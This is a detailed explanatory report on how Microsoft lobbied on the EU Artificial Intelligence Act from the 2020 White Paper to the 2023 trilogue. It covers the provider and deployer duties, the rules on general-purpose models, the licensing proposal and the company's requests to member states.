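# Microsoft's lobbying on the EU AI Act, 2020–2024

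## What was the EU negotiating, and what did Microsoft ask for in 2020 and 2021?

In 2024 the European Union adopted the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the first comprehensive law on AI, to govern the sale and use of AI in its member states. Microsoft, which develops AI and rents it to other organisations through its cloud services, tried to shape the law from the first public consultation in 2020 to the final negotiations of late 2023. It made its public requests in blog posts, speeches and consultation papers. Much of the evidence on its private lobbying comes from emails and meeting minutes obtained under freedom-of-information law by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels research and campaign group critical of corporate lobbying.

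### How the law came about

Three institutions make EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes a proposal. The directly elected European Parliament settles on its own version, and so does the Council, where member-state governments negotiate under a presidency that changes every six months. All three then work out a common text in a closed negotiation known as the trilogue, and Parliament and the Council vote on the result. This process took a little over four years for the AI Act.

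| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | The Commission publishes a White Paper, a consultation document on how to regulate AI; replies close on 14 June |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act; comments close on 6 August |
| December 2022 | The Council agrees its version |
| June 2023 | Parliament votes on its version |
| December 2023 | The trilogue ends in a political agreement |
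| March and May 2024 | Parliament, then the Council, approve the final text |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with its duties starting in stages |

The European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out options, not legal text. Under the main option, "high-risk" applications would have to meet mandatory requirements and pass a check before sale, while other applications could carry a voluntary label. The Commission also invited a debate about which exceptional uses, if any, it should allow for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features).

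By April 2021 the Commission had turned this into a scheme that sorts AI mainly by its use. It proposed to ban a few practices, such as social scoring, in which authorities rate people's trustworthiness from their behaviour. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, would face strict duties, and Annex III of the proposal listed many of these uses. For chatbots and deepfakes, the Commission proposed only that people be told what they are dealing with. Most other AI would have no new obligations. The adopted law kept these categories and added rules for general-purpose AI models, over which Microsoft and the lawmakers later had a separate dispute.

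The Act divides duties mainly between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. A firm that sells CV-screening software is a provider, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer. The 2021 proposal called deployers "users". The provider has most of the duties, including the conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the law before it goes on sale. For most of the uses in Annex III, the Commission proposed that providers carry out this check without an outside body.

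The Commission took this design from EU product-safety law, under which the maker of a toy or a machine tests the finished product, declares that it complies and then sells it. That works well for a product with one purpose. Microsoft based much of its case in 2021 on the fact that many of its AI services have no single purpose.

Microsoft has been on the EU's register of lobbyists since January 2009, according to LobbyFacts' *Microsoft Corporation* (2024). Its Brussels office was on the Rue Montoyer, in the EU quarter. Casper Klynge, previously Denmark's ambassador to the technology industry, led the company's European government affairs team in 2020 and 2021. Cornelia Kutterer, a senior director in the team, often spoke for it on AI.

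### The response to the White Paper

Microsoft did not enter the consultation as an opponent of regulation. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, a study of 24 firms that had published AI principles, found that Microsoft, IBM and Google came to see government rules as unavoidable and from mid-2018 declared themselves willing to cooperate. On 15 June 2020, the day after the consultation closed, Klynge, in *Trust and Excellence Made in Europe*, summed up the company's response in five suggestions:

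- Give firms incentives to adopt internal standards and procedures for trustworthy AI.
- Leave space for beneficial uses, so that the cost of compliance does not keep off the market products that AI would make safer or better.
- Treat risks to safety and risks to fundamental rights differently, because they need different rules and different ways of checking compliance.
- Make clear which requirements apply to developers, deployers and other end users, and give each duty to whoever is best placed to meet it.
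- Rely on existing law as far as possible, and pass new law where it is needed.

Most of this is so general that few people in Brussels would have objected to it, but the first item came with a specific commitment. Klynge wrote that developers should be open about the limitations and risks of any AI system, and that the law should require this, at least for high-risk uses, if they did not do it voluntarily. Microsoft was accepting a binding duty on suppliers like itself, though probably not a burdensome one. A year earlier, Microsoft's *Sharing the benefits of AI-driven growth* (2019) had cited the "transparency note" the company already published for its facial recognition service as a model of such disclosure. The Commission's 2021 proposal included the duty, and so does the adopted Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions that set out what the system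 can do and where its performance is limited.

The fourth suggestion mattered most for what followed. Microsoft (2019) had raised the same idea in comments on a draft checklist from the Commission's expert group on AI, asking for one version for developers and another for deployers and end users. The suggestion was also in line with the Commission's White Paper, which had already distinguished developers from deployers and proposed to place each obligation on whoever could best deal with the risk.

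Klynge's summary doesn't mention conformity assessment or biometric identification, though other respondents were blunt about both. In Meta's *Collaborating on the future of AI governance in the EU*, Facebook opposed checks by regulators or outside auditors before release. It wanted companies to assess their own risks and face penalties if they did so badly. According to Stolton (2020), in *Stakeholders weigh in on EU's future AI plans*, the Center for Data Innovation, a research group, called the planned assessments "onerous and counterproductive", and a computer industry association warned against slow approval procedures. Klynge's remark about the cost of compliance is milder than any of these. Microsoft may have gone further in private. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, wrote that Google, Microsoft and Meta told the Commission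 in meetings that their corporate principles showed they could carry out "robust self-assessment" of high-risk systems. Because that sentence covers all three companies, it is weak evidence of what Microsoft in particular said.

Microsoft's view of facial recognition is easier to establish because the company had stated it elsewhere. In 2019 it wanted the law to make sellers open their systems to outside tests for accuracy and bias. In January 2020 a leaked draft of the White Paper contained a ban on facial recognition in public places for up to five years. TechHQ's *Microsoft, Google clash on proposed EU facial recognition ban* reported that the two companies disagreed, with Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai in favour of a pause. Microsoft preferred regulated use to a ban. When the Commission proposed in 2021 to prohibit most live facial recognition by police in public, with exceptions,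 Kutterer supported the general approach and suggested also requiring the police to be more open about their use of it. The rights group Access Now considered the same exceptions far too broad.

Businesses in general also accepted binding rules in 2020, but wanted somewhat lighter ones than other groups did. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 of the 1,216 replies to the White Paper, leaving out anonymous respondents, private citizens and organisations based outside the EU. The Commission's questionnaire asked respondents to rate the importance of six kinds of mandatory requirement from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). These covered training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy and robustness, human oversight, and liability and safety. The researchers averaged each respondent's answers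 into one score for how strict a law it wanted. Their model estimated average scores of 4.18 for businesses, 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for non-governmental organisations. The difference between technology firms (4.06) and other businesses (4.22) was not statistically significant, although technology firms seemed somewhat less worried about the dangers of AI.

These figures make Microsoft's acceptance of regulation look ordinary for a company in 2020. They are much less informative about its particular concern, because the six questions covered how important a duty was but not who should carry it. A firm can call human oversight "very important" and still expect its customers to provide it.

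### The 2021 feedback and the restaurant

JD Supra reported that the Commission received 304 comments on its proposal by the deadline of 6 August 2021. Microsoft summarised its own comments that autumn in a post titled *A Balancing Act*. The company supported the "vision and direction" of the Act but thought that overly prescriptive rules could hold back AI in Europe.

A restaurant subscribes to a text-analysis service and uses it to pick out favourable customer reviews. If the software misreads a review, the consequences are minor. The restaurant then uses the same software, unchanged, to search CVs for keywords and shortlist job applicants. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, and anyone the software wrongly passes over loses a chance of work.

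This case was awkward under the 2021 proposal because whether a system counted as high-risk depended largely on its intended purpose, which the provider had to define. A supplier could list recruitment among its service's purposes and take on the full high-risk duties for a tool that most customers used harmlessly. If it left recruitment out, it was unclear who had to comply when the restaurant used the tool for recruitment anyway. The draft made a user into a provider if it changed the purpose of a system that was already high-risk, but a review scanner was not high-risk. Kutterer had raised this problem at a public panel soon after the proposal appeared. Microsoft's *Will the EU's planned AI regulation safeguard fundamental rights and encourage innovation?* reports her objection that providers could not define the use of a system with "gazillions of potential uses".

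Microsoft proposed adding a separate role of deployer, responsible for how an AI system is used. It wanted accountability assigned to those closest to the people affected, especially for the uses in Annex III. It argued that suppliers often cannot see what customers do with their services. It also asked the Commission to move a reference to technology suppliers from Recital 60, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, into the binding text.

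Microsoft made a similar argument about monitoring after sale, wanting the duty to fall as close as possible to where a system is used. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) describes the proposal's two main means of enforcement as the provider's conformity assessment and the provider's plan for documenting how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. Microsoft's position makes some sense, since the restaurant sees the shortlist and the supplier does not. But if the software marks down a certain kind of applicant everywhere, the supplier is much better placed to notice than any single restaurant, which sees only its own shortlists, provided that customers report back.

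Finally, Microsoft asked for requirements based on outcomes and processes instead of prescriptive ones. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, gave the clearest example in May 2021. The draft required the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be free of errors, which Crampton wrote "is not possible to achieve in practice" in Microsoft's *Creating a common approach to Responsible AI development in Europe*. Crampton also thought that the Commission relied too heavily on good data to make systems fair. Microsoft preferred to look at the whole life of a system, including the design of the model and measures such as lists of blocked content. A rule about outcomes lets developers choose among such methods, but it gives inspectors less to check against, since people disagree more about what a fair outcome is than about whether a record exists.

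The obvious objection is that this would move work and legal risk from large suppliers to small customers. A restaurant has no access to the training data and no staff who could test a language model for bias. Schyns made this argument against the position technology companies took on general-purpose AI in 2022, which divided responsibilities in the same way. Schyns also reported that the European Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, saw no benefit in that position for its members.

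Microsoft wrote in the 2021 post that suppliers would still be accountable for developing their systems responsibly, which included testing them, providing transparency and adopting governance procedures. This partly answers the objection, because a restaurant that receives honest test results knows a good deal more than one that receives nothing. But it doesn't settle who would carry out the conformity assessment for the CV search or answer to the regulator if the search turned out to be discriminatory. The natural reading of "closest to the potentially impacted citizens" is that the restaurant would do both.

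### Private contacts in April and July 2021

Two documents obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory show that Microsoft was in direct contact with the Commission in the same months. On 26 April 2021, five days after the proposal came out, the company emailed to ask for a meeting. According to Schyns, it wanted to discuss "the right balance on the regulatory front" and how the Act would position Europe relative to the United States and China, where Microsoft said regulation was lighter and investment was growing fast. It also asked which benefits of AI the new rules would help bring about.

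The second document is the minutes of an exchange on 9 July between Microsoft lobbyists and Roberto Viola, then head of DG CNECT, the Commission department in charge of drafting the Act. According to the minutes, they discussed the EU and US positions on the draft, "including the possible impact on start-ups and SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). Schyns presents this as Microsoft arguing in private that the Act would hurt small firms. That may well be right, but the quoted line does not show who raised the subject or what anyone said about it. Microsoft told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was "unable to accommodate" a request for comment.

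Neither document contains a demand that Microsoft was hiding from the public. Kutterer had told the same panel in the spring that certification could be a hurdle for small businesses. Klynge, interviewed in Microsoft's *Casper Klynge shares his thoughts on tech regulation in Europe*, called regulating high-risk uses the right approach and warned against stifling innovation. The comparison with China is sharper in the email than in these public remarks. Microsoft's concern for small firms also conflicts somewhat with its request, which would have given more duties to customers, many of which are small firms.

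### What became of the 2021 requests

The adopted Act replaces the proposal's term "user" with "deployer". The definition stayed almost the same, covering anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for private purposes, but the Act gives deployers more duties. They must put competent people in charge of overseeing a high-risk system, and employers must tell workers before using one on them. Public bodies and some private firms, including banks that score credit, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system. More than a hundred civil-society organisations had called for such an assessment in a joint statement of November 2021. They wanted it in addition to the provider's duties, whereas Microsoft wanted some of those duties moved to the deployer.

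Lawmakers ended up close to Microsoft's position on the restaurant's CV search. Anyone who changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk now counts as its provider, and the original supplier stops being the provider of that particular system. The restaurant would therefore have all of a provider's duties, including conformity assessment, which are heavier than a deployer's. The supplier must help by providing information and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. The objection about small customers still largely applies, because a supplier can avoid even this duty by excluding such uses in its terms.

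Others asked for this too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) said, more directly than Microsoft's own summary did, that a user who turns a general-purpose tool into a high-risk system should have to meet the high-risk requirements. IBM (2021) wanted the law to separate AI tools, which it called building blocks, from finished AI systems. The Belgian government (2021) pointed out in its comments on the draft that AI systems can be repurposed. Because so many parties made similar points, and the Commission's own White Paper supported the general principle, the final wording is poor evidence of Microsoft's influence in particular.

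The other requests had mixed results. The binding text now covers technology suppliers, as Microsoft had asked. Firms that supply components or services for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on what information and access they will give. The softened rule on data requires data sets to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". Crampton, who had criticised the stricter wording, said at the time that others had probably done so before. The list of requirements for high-risk systems otherwise kept its 2021 structure. Providers remained responsible for monitoring after sale, while deployers watch the system in use and report problems, much as the Commission had first proposed.

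The Act did not settle the division of responsibility to Microsoft's satisfaction either. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Asking EU for Clarity on AI Developer Responsibility* (2025) reported that in January 2025 the company was asking the EU to clarify how far developers must go to stop their customers from breaking the new rules.

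## Did Microsoft want rules for general-purpose AI models?

Until the spring of 2023, Microsoft opposed special rules for general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can serve many different uses. It then supported strict rules for the few most capable models, including a licensing requirement, but did not ask the EU to put that requirement into the AI Act.

### How general-purpose AI entered the draft

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not mention or exempt general-purpose AI, but its effect was close to an exemption, as Engler and Renda (2022) explained in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*. (The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, helped to fund their study.) High-risk status depended largely on a system's intended purpose, and a model sold for many uses has none, so its developer would almost never be the provider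 of a high-risk system. A customer who retrained the model to screen job applicants probably would be. The Commission seems to have intended this result. According to Council minutes quoted by Schyns, it at first saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated".

In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council proposed an article stating explicitly that putting a general-purpose system on the market would not in itself trigger any duty. On 13 May 2022 the French presidency instead proposed that providers of general-purpose systems should themselves meet many of the requirements for high-risk systems if customers might use their systems in high-risk ones. These requirements covered risk management, data governance, technical documentation, instructions for customers, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers would also have to declare that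 their systems conformed and register them in an EU database. Almost any general-purpose system could end up in some high-risk use, so Engler and Renda concluded that in practice the duties would apply to all of them.

France's definition was also broad, covering image and speech recognition, translation and question answering, which cloud companies had been selling for years. Firms with fewer than 250 employees and a turnover below €50 million were exempt. A larger provider could avoid the duties by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse. To do this, Microsoft would have had to tell employers, schools and banks not to use its services for high-risk purposes.

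When member states discussed the French text on 17 May, some welcomed it and others wanted general-purpose AI to "not be covered by the regulation", according to the minutes. The Czech presidency, which took over in July, mostly postponed the decision. It explained its new version to the other governments on 23 September in a note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to general-purpose systems. The Commission would have to study the likely effects and technical feasibility before deciding how to adapt the requirements through an implementing act (a follow-up rule that needs the involvement of member states). In a November cover note under the same title, the Council of the EU (2022) added that governments would "keep the final say". Ministers adopted this version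 on 6 December, days after OpenAI, whose largest investor was Microsoft, released ChatGPT.

Schyns called this kicking the can down the road and thought that lobbying had worked, but acknowledged that it is hard to trace how because Council talks are secret. It was at most a partial success for Microsoft, because the Council still said that certain high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI, and Microsoft had asked that there be no section on such AI.

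### The letter to the Czech presidency

Microsoft argued in an open letter to the Czech presidency in autumn 2022, quoted by Schyns, that the Act did not need a separate section on general-purpose AI. It also argued that a provider who does not know what a tool will be used for cannot meet "any of the requirements" for high-risk systems. Google had told the Commission in July that several of the requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for general-purpose systems, and the US government sent the Czech presidency a paper with a similar warning in September.

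In 2021 Microsoft wanted the duty to monitor a system after sale to fall on the party closest to where the system is used. The letter makes a stronger claim, that the supplier cannot comply at all. This claim is also easier to test, because the list of requirements is short.

| Requirement for high-risk systems | What a developer can do without knowing the use | What depends on the use |
|---|---|---|
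| Risk management | Look for faults that would follow the model into any use, such as bias or invented facts | Judge how likely and how serious the harm would be in recruitment, for example |
| Data governance | Record where the training data came from and check it for errors and gaps | Decide whether the data represents the people the system will assess |
| Technical documentation | Describe the model's design, training and test results | Describe the finished system and its purpose |
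| Record-keeping | Build in a way to log activity | Choose which events to log |
| Instructions for customers | State known abilities and limits | Explain how to operate the system for a given task |
| Human oversight | Provide a way to stop the system or reject its output | Choose and train the person in charge |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Run general tests and protect the model against attack | Set the level of accuracy the task needs |

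A developer can do part of the work under every heading, and most of the work on documentation. Human oversight depends almost entirely on the use, but the French presidency had left it off its list, along with record-keeping. The supplier of the text-analysis service that the restaurant used to shortlist job applicants cannot know what makes a good cook. It can, however, test its software on pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name and see whether the scores differ. Microsoft's letter was therefore wrong to say "any".

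Microsoft had a fair case for a narrower argument, that the high-risk requirements should not apply unchanged to general-purpose models. Engler and Renda wanted model developers to have some duties, but they agreed that no developer can foresee every use, and that a separate conformity assessment for each foreseeable use might be impossible. They suggested that developers document their models, indicate which uses they considered safe and sign up to a voluntary code of conduct. This was a weak argument against a section written for what developers do know, and the Czech presidency was by then proposing to adapt the requirements.

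Microsoft's position also left a practical problem for its customers. Many of them use a large model only through an API, an interface that passes requests to a model running on the supplier's computers. They cannot inspect the model and can alter it little or not at all, and because they usually pay by the amount of data they send, extensive testing is expensive. Engler and Renda thought that a firm building a high-risk system this way would find the Act's requirements very difficult, and at times impossible, to meet, even if suppliers had the duties France wanted for them. Microsoft did not explain in its letter, at least in the passages that Schyns quotes, how a company that knows the use but cannot examine the model should deal with this.

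Lawmakers eventually wrote duties that apply before a model is put to a particular use. In a November 2023 draft, the presidency of the Council of the EU (2023) proposed that developers of all general-purpose models evaluate their models, document how they were trained and tested, and give firms building on them the information those firms need.

### The BSA statement and the small firms

On 27 September 2022, ten industry associations, led by the software trade group BSA, published a joint statement asking the EU to "reject the recent proposals on General Purpose AI" (BSA 2022). They objected that the proposals would abandon risk-based regulation and burden low-risk AI with "virtually impossible" duties that would also apply retroactively. They also said the proposals would harm open-source development and slow the uptake of AI in Europe. The Czech presidency had dropped direct application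 of the requirements four days earlier, so the published statement cannot have caused that change, though earlier lobbying may have.

The complaint about open source had support outside the industry. Under the French text, anyone who put a general-purpose model online for free would have counted as placing it on the market. Engler and Renda feared this would deter researchers from sharing their work and recommended an exemption.

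According to Schyns, Microsoft created BSA in 1988, and critics have accused the group of acting on the company's behalf. The statement closely matches Microsoft's letter, but BSA speaks for many software companies, and Schyns gives no evidence that Microsoft drafted the statement or directed the campaign. BSA defended its position to Corporate Europe Observatory, saying that customers mostly use general-purpose AI for low-risk purposes and that the rules would burden developers "large and small" and leave users without useful tools.

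Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary general of the European Digital SME Alliance, the association of small technology firms, said that large technology companies had asked some firms in its network to sign the statement. The Alliance advised them not to. If the law exempted a model's developer, the smaller firm that built a product on the model would bear the full cost of compliance. In Schyns's report, Toffaletti does not name the large companies.

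Allied for Startups, a network of start-up associations, did sign. Its sponsors include Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta. The network says it forms its positions with its member associations and that sponsors have no vote. It also said the proposed duties would cover many European start-ups. The French text's exemption for small and medium-sized firms weakens this argument. The Czech presidency kept special treatment for these firms and tried to stop large companies from using small partners to get around the rules. But a start-up that grew past the size limits would still have lost the exemption.

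### "Not on the technology"

ChatGPT made the question much more urgent for the European Parliament, which had yet to agree its version of the Act. By March 2023 its two lead negotiators were proposing to classify AI that produces complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Microsoft met the Commission that month and wanted regulation to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*.

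Corporate Europe Observatory took this to mean that model development would go largely unregulated and that only the firms applying the models would have duties. This is a natural reading and fits the letter of the previous autumn, though a phrase in a set of minutes is not a full statement of policy. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, told the group that members of Microsoft's ethics team had pressed for voluntary commitments instead of mandatory ones when they met her in March. Her account is one politician's recollection, given to a critic of the company, but it supports the same reading.

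Several AI researchers wanted the opposite. In the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, urged the EU to treat general-purpose models as high-risk and to regulate AI throughout the product's life. Dr Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute warned against limiting the definition of general-purpose AI to a few new technologies.

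### Brad Smith's blueprint

In Washington on 25 May 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, presented a five-point plan for AI law, set out in Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023). A week earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Congress that the most advanced models should require licences, and Microsoft endorsed the idea. On 29 June Smith brought the plan to Brussels, shortly after the Parliament had voted on its version of the Act. The European text, *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (Smith, 2023), compares the five points with the draft law. Foo, who covered the speech for Reuters, observed that such suggestions from large technology companies could help blunt the effect of new rules on their business.

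The plan begins with safety frameworks that governments have already written. In the United States, this was the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary guide to managing AI risks, and Microsoft wanted companies supplying the federal government with critical AI systems to declare that they followed it. In Europe, the Act would be such a framework. Smith added that public authorities buying high-risk systems could demand proof from outside auditors that suppliers met international standards. This went further than the American version and the draft Act, which let most providers of Annex III systems check their own compliance, but it would affect only sales to the public sector.

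Second, Microsoft wanted AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, to have "safety brakes", so that they could detect unintended behaviour and be shut down. It also wanted operators to test these brakes regularly. The draft Act already listed the management of critical infrastructure as a high-risk use and required human oversight. Microsoft's proposal added a requirement that these systems run only in licensed data centres, whose operators could step in if the brake in the application failed.

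#### Applications, models and data centres

The third and most important point was to split the duties among three layers of the technology. For the top layer, applications such as a chatbot or a bank's lending software, Microsoft mostly wanted governments to enforce existing law. It argued that a bank that may not discriminate when it grants mortgages may not do so with AI either, and that "in many areas, we don't need new laws and regulations". This is in tension with the AI Act, whose high-risk requirements are new law for applications. Smith accepted those requirements in Brussels, writing that Microsoft "fully" supported the duties of high-risk developers to manage risks, test their systems and monitor them after sale. In many cases, the developer of the high-risk system would be a Microsoft customer rather than Microsoft itself.

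Below the applications are the models. Microsoft proposed that a new government agency license the development and deployment of "highly capable" foundation models. Developers would have to:

- give notice of large training runs in advance;
- assess whether a model had dangerous capabilities;
- let internal and outside experts test it extensively before release;
- keep monitoring it afterwards.

Microsoft suggested that regulators initially decide which models needed a licence by how much computing power was used to train them. It expected this measure to become less useful as better algorithms got more out of the same computing power, and wanted regulators to move soon to a threshold based on what models can do.

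The bottom layer is the data centres where these models are trained and run. Their operators would need a licence too, with conditions on cybersecurity, physical security and possibly export controls. Microsoft borrowed part of this from banking, whose "know your customer" rules make banks verify clients' identities. A model developer would have to use a licensed data centre, and in sensitive cases the company dealing with the customer would have to check who was using the model. Operators might also report very large uses of computing power to a regulator. Microsoft included this layer to help with enforcement, because a data centre full of specialised chips is far harder to move across a border than a finished model, which is a set of files.

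The Parliament's draft also required developers of foundation models to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers whose models generate content would also have to disclose that the content was AI-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. But the draft did not require a licence or include rules for data centres like those Microsoft proposed. Microsoft's plan was stricter than the draft for a handful of models and lighter for the rest. Smith asked the EU to concentrate on "a defined class of highly capable foundation models", close to the narrowing that Hanna had warned against.

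In the European text, Smith placed the licence and the obligations for data centres in a voluntary G7 code rather than in the Act. Countries that signed the code would build it into their national systems, so it could eventually have become binding. Three months later, in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), Microsoft supported a plan by the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley for licensing under an independent oversight body. Timing may partly explain why Microsoft asked for licences in American law but left them to a voluntary code in its proposals to Europe. By June 2023 the EU institutions were reconciling texts that contained no licences, and a new scheme would have been hard to add. Even so, Microsoft asked for less in the AI Act, which was much closer to adoption than any American law.

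#### Transparency and partnerships

The fourth point, transparency, matched the draft Act most closely. Smith supported telling people when they are dealing with AI, labelling AI-generated content and keeping a public database of high-risk systems, all of which the draft already provided for. Microsoft's position papers that autumn asked to narrow some of the disclosure duties. Microsoft also promised an annual report on its own practices and wanted academic researchers to have more access to computing power, which the draft's transparency rules did not cover. In the fifth point, Smith called for governments and companies to work together on matters such as protecting democracy and teaching AI skills, but almost none of what he asked for could be included in a law like the AI Act.

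### Would licences protect Microsoft?

Licensing tends to favour established firms, because the cost of audits, security and lawyers is small for a company of Microsoft's size and can be prohibitive for a new one. Microsoft also offered to help governments decide which models should need a licence, which would give it a say in which of its competitors' models faced those costs. Licensing data centres could also favour Microsoft, which rents them out. It had built one in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips for OpenAI's exclusive use. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, told Corporate Europe Observatory that generative AI was built on "existing concentration in data and computing power". Licences could make such a market harder to enter, though von Thun was not discussing them.

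Microsoft anticipated part of this, writing that it wanted to regulate only a small number of models at the frontier, not the "rich ecosystem of AI models that exists today". It also said that a licensed data centre would not have to belong to a large cloud company like itself, and that developers could choose among several suppliers or build their own. Microsoft did not propose a number for the licensing threshold. These assurances would have meant most with a high threshold, because the first firms to need a licence would have been the leading developers. With a low threshold, or one that regulators failed to raise as computing became cheaper, the burden would also have reached smaller developers.

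### How much had changed

Microsoft changed its position between March and June 2023. It had earlier asked for rules "not on the technology", but by June it wanted governments to control the training of certain models before anyone had built an application on them. It also proposed advance risk assessments and testing, which contradicted its claim in autumn 2022 that a provider can do nothing without knowing a model's purpose.

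But the two positions are closer than they look. In 2022 the Council was discussing a category broad enough to include translation and speech recognition, while the models Microsoft wanted licensed in 2023 were few and much more powerful. Microsoft's position on ordinary general-purpose tools, which most of its customers were using, had changed very little. Smith told his Brussels audience that those "closest to relevant decisions on design, deployment, and use" were best placed to comply. Including "design" gave model developers some of the responsibility, which Microsoft had not done in its 2022 letter, but the rest was the argument it had been making since 2021.

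## What did Microsoft ask for in the final negotiations of 2023, and what did the law say?

When the trilogue began in June 2023, Parliament and the Council both wanted rules for general-purpose AI, so Microsoft could no longer expect to keep them out of the Act. It instead tried to narrow them, in papers it sent to member-state governments. The adopted law came close to Microsoft's requests on outside testing, energy reporting and self-assessment. Lawmakers went against the company on copyright, AI-generated text and duties for less capable models.

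### Article 28b and the Council's text

Parliament set out its rules for foundation models in a new Article 28b. Besides the duties on foreseeable risks and copyrighted training material, it contained a list of more technical ones. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, described them when Parliament's committees agreed the text in May. Developers would have to:

- check whether their data sources were suitable and possibly biased;
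- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity;
- meet sustainability standards;
- write documentation and instructions for firms building on the model;
- register the model in an EU database.

The Council had left the Commission to adapt the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems later. Article 28b put duties directly into the law and applied them to the model, whatever its eventual use and before anyone had built it into a system. It was narrower than the Council's text because it covered only models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, which probably excluded ordinary speech recognition.

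Microsoft preferred Parliament's version. It told member states that the Council's approach would classify as high-risk many general-purpose systems that Microsoft considered low-risk, and it welcomed Parliament's "more targeted approach". This was a partial concession, because a year earlier it had opposed any separate section on general-purpose AI, but both versions now contained one. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights groups, disliked how narrow Parliament's text was.

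### The requests to member states

Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers by Microsoft and other companies through freedom-of-information requests to the Swedish government. It mostly quotes only a few words at a time from Microsoft's papers, and it chose the quotations to support its argument that large technology companies were weakening the Act. The quotations are good evidence of what Microsoft asked for, but they often leave out its reasons. The group quotes Microsoft's first paper next to one that Google sent in early September, but it doesn't say when Microsoft's was sent.

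**Independent experts.** Microsoft wanted to remove "references to independent experts" from the rules on foundation models. Article 28b listed using such experts as one suitable way to find risks and evaluate a model, but did not require it. Microsoft said its aim was "feasible requirements". Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) gives fuller reasons for resisting compulsory outside testing. The paper argues that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, had no settled standards, that qualified testers were scarce, and that the same testers might learn several competitors' secrets.

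The objection is that a developer checking its own model has a reason to overlook faults that would delay the release. Microsoft seemed to accept this in May, when it included outside testing in its licensing plan. It may have thought outside testing was right for a few licensed models and excessive for the rest, but deleting the references to it would have removed it for all models.

**Unreleased models.** Microsoft also asked for an exemption for "foundational models that are not placed on the market". Product-safety law generally applies when a product goes on sale, and documenting every experiment would produce a lot of paperwork about models that nobody outside the company uses. Article 28b already avoided this, because it applied only once a developer made a model available or put it into service. The exemption would therefore have mattered mainly for models that a company runs itself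 and never sells. Such a model could still affect many people, for example if the company used it to run its own search engine.

**AI disclosure.** Microsoft wanted transparency duties to cover only "image, audio and video". According to Corporate Europe Observatory, those duties included telling people that they are dealing with AI, so many text chatbots would have been exempt. Google argued that techniques for marking AI-generated content were experimental and suited only some formats. That is a fair point about hidden marks in text, but a chatbot can display a notice without any new technique. Smith had supported such notices in Brussels in June. Either Microsoft had changed its mind over the summer or it was asking only about the marking of content, and the quote is too short to tell which.

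**Copyright.** The summary of copyrighted training material was "disproportionate and burdensome", Microsoft wrote. Copyright arises without registration, so a developer that has collected hundreds of billions of words from the web cannot easily tell which of them somebody owns. Rights holders had a strong reply. EU law lets them opt out of having their work used for training, and they can hardly check whether a developer has respected this if they do not know what it used. Corporate Europe Observatory also pointed out that Microsoft was being sued over copyright, which gave it a reason to disclose little. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, lists Microsoft among the AI companies that had offered their customers extra legal protection. (This is the same Cornelia Kutterer who had spoken for Microsoft on AI; she had since left the company.)

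Microsoft wanted the rules to refer to "energy efficiency" instead of environmental impact. Energy is easier to measure than water use or the effects of making chips, which depend partly on suppliers. But efficiency is energy per unit of work, so a model can become more efficient while its total consumption rises.

In a proposal dated 1 December 2023, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) informally estimated what disclosure would cost developers. It expected a minimal cost for reporting energy use and emissions, and "some cost" for describing the training data, partly because lawyers might have to review it. The estimates covered only technical work, not legal staff. The centre also asked developers who called compliance expensive to say which items were onerous. Microsoft runs its own data centres, so it was better placed than most developers to report on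 energy.

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, a system for one of the uses listed in Annex III was automatically high-risk. Parliament added the condition that the system also pose a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have to notify the authorities, and could face penalties if it was wrong. Microsoft supported the exception but not the notification requirement, which it said could cause "enforcement challenges" because authorities lacked resources. It proposed that companies keep their self-assessments and show them to the authorities on request.

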